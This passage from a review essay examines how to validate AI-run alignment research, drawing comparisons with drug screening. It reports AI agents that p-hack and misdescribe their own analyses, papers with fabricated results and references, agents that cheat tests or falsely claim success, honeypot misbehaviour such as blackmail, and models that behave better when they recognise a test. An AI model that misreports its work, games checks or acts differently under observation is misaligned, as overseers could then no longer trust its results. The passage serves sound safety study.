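No model was reliably the best searcher. On the recipe task, one method had the agent invent difficult queries and adapt them to the answers. With this method, 83% of findings were false when Gemini 3.5 Flash was the agent, but only 8% were when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. When the agent instead sampled several answers to each query, GPT-4o had the lowest rate of false findings, at 20%, and Claude's rate was 52%. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact figures are dated. But the rates varied so much that a low rate for one combination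 of agent and method is weak evidence of a low rate for another.

### E-values and the eBH rule

Madras and colleagues tested a remedy that uses e-values, which measure evidence as the result of a bet. A bettor stakes $1 against the hypothesis that there is no pattern, on terms that bring no profit on average if that hypothesis is true. The e-value is the number of dollars the bettor ends up with. Formally, an e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no pattern. An e-value of 100 is strong evidence because, if there were no pattern, the bet would have at most a 1% chance of turning $1 into $100 or more.

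A p-value can be turned into an e-value with a formula:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses in advance. With κ at 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5 ÷ √p. A p-value of 0.25 then gives an e-value of 1, which is no evidence either way. A p-value of 0.05 gives 2.2, and 0.0025 gives 10. A large e-value from a single round therefore requires a very small p-value, but e-values from successive rounds of fresh queries can be multiplied, so two rounds at 10 each make 100. The result stays valid even if the agent looks at the evidence after each round to decide whether to continue, a practice that would make an ordinary p-value misleading.

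The eBH rule is the counterpart of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. It sorts the hypotheses from the largest e-value to the smallest and accepts the longest list, of length k, whose last member satisfies:

e-value ≥ number of hypotheses ÷ (target rate × k)

With 100 hypotheses and a target rate of 0.1, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 1,000 to be accepted. Ten findings can be accepted together if each has an e-value of at least 100, and twenty if each has at least 50.

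A short proof shows that this rule keeps the average false share at or below the target. If the rule accepts k findings, each false one adds 1/k to the false share. With 100 hypotheses and a target of 0.1, an accepted finding has an e-value of at least 1,000/k, so 1/k is at most a thousandth of its e-value. The false share is therefore at most a thousandth of the sum of the e-values of all the false hypotheses. There are at most 100 false hypotheses, and the e-value of each averages at most 1, so the false share averages at most 0.1.

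Nothing in this argument requires the hypotheses to be independent. That suits AI agents, which often propose many versions of one idea.

Madras and colleagues gave each search method half of its queries to look for patterns and kept the other half to test those patterns. The table shows the estimated false discovery rates, averaged over the text tasks and the image tasks.

| How the agent searched | Text, no test | Text, with eBH | Images, no test | Images, with eBH |
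|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the target model about itself | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Spread queries over fixed categories | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Repeated queries in fewer categories | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Invented difficult queries and adapted them | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Kept a full log and planned from it | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Only one result clearly missed the target of 0.1, at 0.19. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the agents' hypotheses were too loosely worded to test properly.

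True discoveries fell by 36% on average for the same number of queries. Halving the search probably caused part of this loss, which varied widely. On the text tasks, agents that invented difficult queries went from 7.5 claims per run to 2.7, but their confirmed findings fell only from 3.1 to 2.6. Agents that spread their queries over fixed categories lost three quarters of their confirmed findings.

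### How DISCO recovers some of the lost discoveries

The eBH rule needs a maximum number of hypotheses, set before the search begins. Unused places count as hypotheses with no evidence, so a team that allows for 100 and tests 50 faces an e-value threshold twice as high as if it had allowed for 50. The proof behind the rule doesn't hold if the team counts only the hypotheses tested, because the agent decides how many to test partly from the results, which makes the count depend on the e-values.

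DISCO, the new method in the paper, limits what the agent can see. When the agent chooses its next hypothesis, it sees only whether the evidence for each earlier one is weak, moderate or strong, not the target model's answers. It must choose the statistical test for a hypothesis before sending the first query. Testing of a hypothesis ends when its e-value reaches 50 or after three rounds of queries. Madras and colleagues then simulate worthless hypotheses under the same rules to work out how far to adjust the threshold. They also tested a version in which the agent sees everything but must meet a higher threshold, and averaged the results of the two versions.

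DISCO produced about seven confirmed findings per run on both the text and the image tasks, while the most similar method with a fixed maximum produced just over four. The estimated false discovery rate was 0.01 or less. But on the symmetry task, DISCO produced only about one confirmed finding per run, no more than simpler methods did.

A much cruder rule performed almost as well. It accepts a hypothesis as soon as its own e-value is high enough, regardless of how many others the agent has tried. This rule confirmed 7.9 findings per run on text and 5.9 on images, also with an estimated false discovery rate of 0.01, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on that rate. In simulations where real patterns were rare, it accepted too many false ones, as expected with a low base rate.

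All these rates depend on a recheck by the same agent, on the same target model, with AI graders that the agent set up. The recheck can show that an agent read too much into a few examples, but it can't expose artefacts. For example, a grader that mislabelled left-handed people as right-handed would probably do so again, and the false pattern would count as confirmed.

### Asking for a finding when there is none

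*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) avoided this problem by using simulated data. It simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, half of whom were randomly assigned to the programme. The data contained nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and self-rated health, each measured after six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any of them.

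The agents were told that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. They could explore the data freely, and had to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. The agents reported a p-value below 0.05 in 54% to 98% of the trials, whereas an analysis fixed in advance would do so in about 5%.

The last column shows how many independent tests (m) an agent would need to run, reporting only the best result, to reach the same rate. These numbers come from the formula for uncounted trials, 1 − 0.95^m.

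| Agent | Trials with a reported p-value of 0.05 or less | Equivalent number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |

These were recent models, so the problem has not disappeared with better agents. The request invited a positive result, and a neutral request might have produced fewer false findings. But research agents often work under similar pressure, since a leaderboard also rewards whoever finds the largest improvement.

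Opus, Sonnet and Sol corrected nearly all their significant results for multiple testing, and they typically reported running more than 300 tests. Luna corrected 58% of its significant results. But no agent ever gave the corrected p-value as its headline answer. Depending on the agent, 31% to 85% of the reports with a significant result opened without any concrete reason to doubt it.

The agents' own counts of their tests are also unreliable. In placebo runs on another dataset, Sol counted from 12 to 1,252 tests. An agent counts the tests it ran, but it would have run others if the data had been slightly different, and a valid correction has to allow for those too.

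### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues correct the p-value by running the agent again. This is hard to do with a human analyst, who would remember the first attempt. The agent can start afresh each time, and its analysis is a program that the researchers can run on other data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, for example 200 of the 2,000 participants.
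2. Run the agent's original analysis on each. Put the subsamples where the p-value is at least as low as the one the agent reported into a "favourable" group, and the others into an "unfavourable" group.
3. Give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions, and record how often they choose the same analysis.
4. Compare the two frequencies.

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, the result did not influence the choice and the p-value stands. If it chooses the analysis mainly when the result looks good, the p-value has to rise:

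corrected p = p × F ÷ (p × F + (1 − p) × U)

F is how often the agent chooses the analysis in the favourable group, and U is how often it does so in the unfavourable group.

Gunsilius and colleagues applied this method to survey data from a 1994 study of minimum wages and employment in fast-food restaurants. GPT-6-Luna reported that a higher minimum wage had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.025. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. After allowing for the limited number of replays, the upper bound on the corrected p-value was 0.052, so the finding was no longer significant at the 5% level.

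The correction brought false findings down to about 5% in three sets of tests:

| Data, all with no true effect | Who chose the analysis | False findings before | False findings after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six simulated outcomes | A fixed rule that usually takes the lowest p-value | about 22% | 4.2% |
| Simulated employment programme | GPT-6-Luna | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Three published studies with a placebo treatment | GPT-6-Luna | 97.1% | 5.9% |

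A simple program made the choices in the test that produced the 4.2% rate, so that test checks the mathematics but not how agents behave. The 5.1% rate comes from five false findings in 99 datasets and the 5.9% rate from six in 102, so the true rates could easily be twice or half as high. In the individual published studies, the corrected rate ranged from 0% to 8.8%.

The corrected test also misses more real effects than a test chosen in advance. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected the effect 49% of the time, and the test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 88% and 99%.

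Replays also showed that an agent's account of its own conduct can be wrong. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, Luna called its further regressions a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But it was 2.4 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was favourable as it was overall. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to report the most striking result in the minimum-wage data, and replays found no sign that results had influenced its choice. The same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so good conduct on one task does not guarantee good conduct on another.

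The main obstacle to using the correction in alignment experiments is computing time. In the simulated trials, it used up to 640 replays per finding. A search like the one Chen and colleagues ran, with about 150 training runs of half an hour each, takes some 75 processor-hours, so 640 replays would take 48,000. Testing the winner on fresh data takes much less computing time. Replaying, like any repeat of the same test, can't detect a flawed benchmark. It also relies on the agent to state correctly which analysis it ran.

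### Papers that do not match their experiments

Statistical corrections don't help if the reported numbers are wrong. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents produce computer science papers, from the idea to the final text. Their set-up, ResearchArena, gave the agents only brief guidelines. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 topics, for a total of 117 papers.

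An AI reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of 10, between its averages for human papers that a leading conference had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). But this reviewer could barely tell good papers from bad. It scored the accepted papers only 0.25 points above the rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored them 1.5 points above. When other AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, the average scores of all three agents' papers fell.

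Two of the researchers then checked each paper against its files.

| Problem | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match the results or code | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too small for the claim | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Some of the mismatches are less serious than invented results. The first row includes papers that misstated a setting, and the second includes real references with the wrong details. Still, Kimi Code reported results for comparison methods it had never run. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

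Codex was the most honest of the three agents, but often because it attempted less. Many of its papers were pilot studies, and 41% had too little evidence for their claims, compared with about half across all three agents. Some, for example, relied on a single small dataset or random seed. Faster processors did not improve Codex's scores, so the weakness seems to come from how it planned its experiments.

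Newer versions have since replaced all three models, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Zhang and colleagues checked only the agents' papers this way, so the study can't show whether people would have done better. It does show that a reviewer who sees only the paper can miss most of its problems.

An earlier experiment measured how much the extra material helps. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, using traps that each targeted one kind of misconduct. The researchers invented a puzzle in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects rows of coloured shapes, so the systems could not have seen the answers in training.

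Luo and colleagues made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong to catch systems that looked at them. A system that had not looked could expect to score at most about 80% or 70%, so a higher score would reveal that it had. Neither system cheated this way, but both sometimes replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data of their own without mentioning it in the paper.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model judge whether pieces of research contained such flaws. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. The two systems and the models behind them are now old. A stronger reviewer might do better in both conditions, but no reviewer can detect a change of dataset from a paper that doesn't mention it.

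Reviewers often can't get the material they need to reproduce an AI research system's run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but random seeds or records of what the system did had been released for only 38%.

### Choosing the final result

The most serious flaw Luo and colleagues found was in how the systems chose which experiments to report. Both systems could see test-set scores while choosing, and they favoured experiments that did well on the test set, even if those experiments had scored poorly during development. The test set was therefore no longer held out, and the published score was subject to the winner's curse.

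Hiding the test set solves only part of the problem, because an agent still needs a score to guide its search. Machine-learning researchers usually get this score from a validation set, which is data set aside for comparing candidate models. After hundreds of comparisons, the winner's curse applies to the best validation score too.

*AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on research agents, cites a 2025 experiment by Toledo and colleagues on MLE-bench, a collection of 75 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. They let agents search as usual but chose the final entry by its score on the hidden test set. The share of competitions in which the agents won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, so the agents had often found a better entry than the one they would otherwise have submitted. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to repeated use of the validation set and to agents inflating the scores they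 reported for their own work.

Better selection would probably gain less than the 9 to 13 points. Toledo and colleagues used the test scores both to choose the entry and to award the medal, so some of the chosen entries were merely lucky on the test set. The agents also date from 2025, and newer ones may choose better.

Heavy use of a validation set does not always cause much overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the gap between validation scores and true performance, which could in principle be large, stays small in ordinary machine-learning research. Its explanation, summarized in the title, is that a solution with a short description can encode few quirks of particular examples. An agent that adds special cases to its code after each failure would lose this protection.

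## Whether alignment tests measure alignment

A result can hold up on new data even if the test measures the wrong thing. Drug researchers therefore ask whether an assay's scores predict what happens in patients. Alignment researchers cannot yet check whether their tests predict which models will be safe, because nobody has a record of which models turned out to be safe when it mattered. They can study a weaker property called construct validity, which is how well a test measures the intended concept. An honesty benchmark has low construct validity if a model can score well on it by being vague.

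### How benchmark designers justify their tests

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark for language models, drawn from six leading conferences up to 2024. A team of 29 experts answered the same questions about each paper.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
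| Compared the benchmark with others for similar concepts | 35% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16% |

Forty-eight percent of the definitions were for concepts whose meaning researchers dispute. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8% of the sample, often had this problem because they targeted goals such as "harmlessness". An agent that raises a harmlessness score has improved harmlessness as one team defines it, and another team may not accept that definition.

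The figures describe what the papers reported, so they can't show how many benchmarks are invalid. The experts' answers were also partly a matter of opinion. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, such as Petri. Still, screening laboratories routinely measure the scatter of their controls before they trust a plate, but only about one in six benchmark papers reported anything comparable.

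### Tests with the same label

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used benchmark scores to test validity. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Two benchmarks for the same concept should rank the models similarly, and benchmarks for different concepts should agree less.

Capability benchmarks correlated strongly with each other, about as strongly between reasoning and knowledge as within each category. But for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label were often near zero or negative. A model that ranks as the least biased on one test may rank among the most biased on another.

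Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. Those scored by an AI judge tended to agree with one another, and once the researchers accounted for this, being meant to test the same concept no longer predicted agreement. Similarly, two drug assays that both rely on luciferase would agree on some false hits because they share a detection method.

Some benchmarks seem to measure a different concept from the one in their description. BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, so a developer could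 raise it by improving reasoning without reducing bias. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new model.

Benchmarks may disagree even when all of them are well made. "Bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies, and Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations may reflect the concept itself rather than flaws in the benchmarks. Either way, when an agent is trying to raise a score, progress on one benchmark is poor evidence of progress on the others. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on one jailbreak benchmark barely improved results on three others.

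### Training on the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how a test can lose its validity when developers train on similar material. They studied "honeypots", fictional scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Its main training had ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so that training could not have included discussion of them.

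The obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI resists the temptation. The researchers also tried a less direct method, in which the AI advises a user with an ethical dilemma rather than facing temptation itself. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
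|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with answers that resist | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with answers that also discuss the ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models look equally safe in this table, but they differed in a separate automated audit that covers a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on giving advice did better than the others. Anthropic saw a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it trained on honeypots and released. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypots.

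A honeypot score of 1% meant different things for two models because they had reached it in different ways. Kutasov and colleagues call training directly on the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A dose-response check would not have revealed the problem, since training on more honeypot data lowered the honeypot score further.

The result comes from one company's models, and the audit that exposed the difference is also imperfect. Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of the audit and say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they did not cover. They also found that the advice method's reliability depends heavily on the quality of the advice. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour in the honeypots was 19%.

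### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it has worked out that someone is testing it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked the models up to five questions about each record, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure the model.

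The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. Small differences between scores mean little, because a poor choice of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, already has more capable successors, which can probably recognise tests at least as well.

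Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that noticing a test unprompted, mentioning it and behaving differently because of it are separate matters. The evidence on whether models act on what they notice is mixed.

Some of the best evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that were linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model and observed the effect, although suppressing these patterns may also have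 altered other behaviour. Bharadwaj reports that the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute studied models that anyone can download and found that newer ones say more often that they are being tested, which makes them look safer than they are.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, reports that Knecht and colleagues saw little change in reasoning models' behavior when the models remarked that they were being tested. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that test awareness has a significant effect on safety, which differs between models. Both findings could hold if only some models react to tests, or if a model's remarks don't reliably show what it has noticed. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most downloadable models almost never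 mentioned a test in scenarios like the honeypots, so a monitor that searches for such remarks could easily miss test awareness.

This could mislead a research agent. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it takes to be real and in 1% of those that it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If a new training method only raises recognition to 95%, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. The method appears to roughly halve misbehaviour, but the model still misbehaves 10% of the time in real use. Repeating the test would not expose the error, because the same artefact would recur each time.

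*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. A drug-screening laboratory similarly discards a plate when its controls fail.

### False findings inside a model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might reveal that a model has recognised a test even when it writes nothing about it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls for evaluators to have access to these internals. But interpretability methods can also produce false hits.

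*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to human emotions because the analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

Méloux and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on language models. They used probes, which are simple programs trained to predict a property of a text from the numbers a model computes as it processes that text. Researchers often take a probe's success as a sign that the model represents the property, and they usually judge that success by comparing the probe with guessing. Méloux and colleagues also compared each probe with probes on 100 copies of the model whose trained numbers they had replaced with random ones, so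 the copies had learned nothing.

Probes trained on BERT, an early language model, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones did much better than guessing at every layer. But a statistical test could not distinguish their results from those of probes on the random copies at any layer. This can happen because even a random network gives each word its own pattern of numbers, and a probe can learn which patterns go with bad reviews, so the researcher credits the model with something the probe learned.

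Some results passed this test. Probes identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies, though this margin was much smaller than their margin over guessing. Probes that predicted the location of places from their names also did better on the final layers of another model than on the random copies.

Correcting for the number of tests would remove the salmon's false result but not the one for film reviews, which was large and would appear every time. The random copies served as a negative control and showed that the film-review result was an artefact. A probe for deception needs the same check, since it might only be detecting words that are common in deceptive answers. The check takes little compute, because twenty random copies are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05 and researchers don't have to retrain the model.

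Random copies can't settle every question about a model's internals. Méloux and colleagues describe a tiny network that copies its input to two components, A and B, and switches its output on if either is on. A researcher who turns off B will find that A alone explains the output perfectly, and one who turns off A will find the same for B. Researchers can discover that both matter only by forcing one component on. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which experiments would distinguish between the rival explanations.

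Validating a detector of test awareness is even harder, because nobody can observe whether a model has classified its situation as a test. Anthropic researchers, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, used a method that describes a model's internal activity in words. They could check it only indirectly, by confirming that test awareness appeared in its descriptions more often on tests than in real use, and less often when they made a test more realistic.

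### Errors that reviewers miss

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that research agents working with tests like these could lead developers to trust a dangerous model, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The danger is that the overall safety assessment, a judgement from all the evidence of how likely an AI system is to be safe, could be wrong.

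That judgement depends on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which people make systematic errors in judging. Deciding how much an honesty benchmark reveals about a model's honesty in real use is such a task, unlike checking a mathematical proof. Even a routine experiment involves smaller decisions of this kind, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous conversation.

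People make errors in these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find, mainly because developers train agents on human approval. This training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, in work that contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. The reviewers catch 74 errors and miss 26. If training then removes 70 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, they catch 11 and miss 19. The number caught falls by 85%, but the number missed falls by only about a quarter. Reviewers who see so few errors may also start to check less carefully.

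Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. Later, agents may produce arguments that people cannot follow.

The claim that AI agents will make errors people can't detect is partly conjecture. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models produce misleading work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. But people detected those cases, so they provide little evidence about errors that people can't detect. Bowkis and colleagues propose a better test, which would use tasks that experts can mark reliably and non-experts can't, and measure how often the non-experts miss the agents' errors.

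### Ten studies with one false assumption

Bowkis and colleagues' other main concern is that correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before any study. A safe model passes each study 90% of the time. An unsafe model passes 30% of the time if the study's main assumption is true, but 90% of the time, the same as a safe model, if the assumption is false. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being false.

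An unsafe model therefore passes a single study with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. A safe model is 0.9 ÷ 0.36 = 2.5 times as likely to pass. If each study has its own assumption, ten passes multiply the odds of safety by 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. If all ten share one assumption, an unsafe model can pass them all because that assumption is false, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰. This is a tenth of the probability that a safe model passes all ten, so no number of such passes can multiply the odds of safety by more than ten.

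| Studies passed | Chance the model is unsafe, separate assumptions | Chance the model is unsafe, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 14% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

After ten passes, someone who treats the studies as independent will underestimate the danger almost 900-fold, even though no study has reported anything false. Ninety more studies of the same kind would not help, but one with a different assumption would lower the risk from 9.1% to 3.8%.

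The ceiling depends on the invented 10%, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for a real assumption. Some shared assumptions are easy to identify, such as when several papers use the same interpretability method. Others come from the agents themselves, which may be copies of one model with the same blind spots. A group of papers can also be dependent even when no two of them seem related. People share assumptions too, but a team of agents can produce a hundred papers before anyone questions the assumption behind the first.

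### Where the comparison with drugs breaks

Drug companies can test a dangerous compound on people fairly safely because they start with a few volunteers and low doses. A developer can likewise find a model's common faults by releasing it to a few users, but a cautious developer will not give the model the power to do serious damage, so the release will not show how it behaves with that power. For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment researchers cannot rely on trial and error, which has corrected most of the mistakes in other sciences. An overconfident assessment may lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

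Compounds also don't react to being tested, whereas many patients feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient. Trial designers therefore give the comparison group an inactive pill that looks like the drug. The equivalent in alignment research would be a test that a model can't distinguish from real use, but the models Li and colleagues studied could usually distinguish the two.

An AI system may also help to design, run and grade the tests for its own successor. If both models have the same flaw from shared training data, the older one may fail to test for it. Drug screens don't have this problem, because the compound plays no part in designing the assay.

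In other ways, alignment researchers are better off. They can test exact copies of a model in situations that differ in only one detail, whereas no two patients are alike and a comparable clinical trial can take years. Kutasov and colleagues did this by changing the name of the AI in a honeypot. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude, which suggested that its safety training did not fully apply when it played a different character.

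Researchers can also build models with known flaws. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity, which made it behave during a test as it did with real users. A model like this can serve as the positive control that most alignment benchmarks lack. If an audit can't find a planted flaw, it is unlikely to find a similar one that arose by accident.

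Finding a planted flaw is weaker evidence, because natural flaws may be harder to find. Similarly, a drug assay with a high Z′ can still miss weakly active compounds.

### The case for optimism

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an online essay, argues that people exaggerate the difference between safety research and other fields. Only the final goal, ensuring that a far more capable AI is safe, is unusually hard to verify. Reviewers can judge whether a safety experiment is technically correct, or whether a tool works as intended, as well as they can in any other science. Other fields also depend on proxies. Nobody can train an AI drug researcher by waiting to see whether each of its ideas cures Alzheimer's disease, because that would take far too long. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to learn how to train AI to do good research without quick access to the true outcome, and safety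 research would benefit from what they learn.

This argument is convincing about training research agents but less reassuring about relying on their conclusions. The drugs that enter human trials have all done well in cells and animals, yet only about 14% of them win approval. Companies abandon some for commercial reasons, but many fail because they don't work or aren't safe in people. This is the success rate in a mature industry that has had decades of trials to learn which proxies to trust. If alignment tests predicted alignment equally well, most of the methods that passed them would still fail, and there would be no trial to catch the failures. The essay concedes that the last step is harder in AI safety, and a safety assessment can't avoid it.

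Carlsmith (2025) offers a more detailed reason for hope in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He sorts research by how people judge it. For some work, they only check whether a number went up. "Normal science", such as most of biology, also requires judgement about whether the data fit a hypothesis, but people have a good record of eventually getting this right. In conceptual work, such as philosophy, they can only think about the arguments, and their record is much worse. Carlsmith considers much alignment research to be normal science, and he proposes to automate that part first and use the results to develop better ways of checking the conceptual part.

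The experiments on test validity support the first half of this plan. Kutasov and colleagues found that honeypot training did not carry over to a wider audit, and then found a method that did. In another case, researchers used random copies of BERT to show that a seemingly solid result was false. Both errors were caught with ordinary scientific methods, and research agents could run checks like these routinely.

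The second half is harder to support, because some of the judgements that Carlsmith classes as conceptual also arise inside the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues could measure whether an improvement in honeypots carried over to their audit. But no experiment on present models can fully settle whether the audit resembles the situations in which a future model could do serious harm, so researchers have to use their judgement. Carlsmith accepts that his plan could fail at evaluation. He also warns that AI capabilities may advance too quickly for researchers to carry it out.

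## What happened when drug screening and AI research outgrew checking

In the 1990s drug companies learned to test compounds far faster, but they did not get more new drugs per dollar spent. AI has since made drug candidates and mathematical proofs easy to produce. In each case the slow step is finding out which results are good.

### Seventy screens for new antibiotics

Scientists published the first complete bacterial genome in 1995. GlaxoSmithKline hoped to pick new drug targets from such genomes and screen its library for compounds that blocked them. *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007), the company's own account, covers more than 300 genes and 70 screening campaigns over seven years.

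The campaigns produced five leads, according to slides by Vallance (2014), who was then the company's head of research. The slides also include figures for Pfizer.

| | Screens | Leads | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlaxoSmithKline, antibacterials | 70 | 5 | 7% |
| Pfizer, antibacterials | 62 | 4 | 6.5% |
| Industry average, all diseases | not given | not given | 80% |

At the average rate, these 132 screens would have produced about 106 leads instead of nine.

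Vallance's explanation is that there were many good targets but few good leads. Improving a compound's effect on bacteria is hard, especially for Gram-negative bacteria, whose extra outer membrane keeps many molecules out. An antibiotic also has to reach very high concentrations in the body without harming the patient. Most of GlaxoSmithKline's screens used enzymes, and a compound can block an enzyme in a plate even if it cannot get inside a living bacterium.

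That flaw in the assay is probably not the whole explanation. Pfizer also screened whole bacterial cells, which a compound must enter to reach most targets, and did no better. The libraries may have held few suitable molecules.

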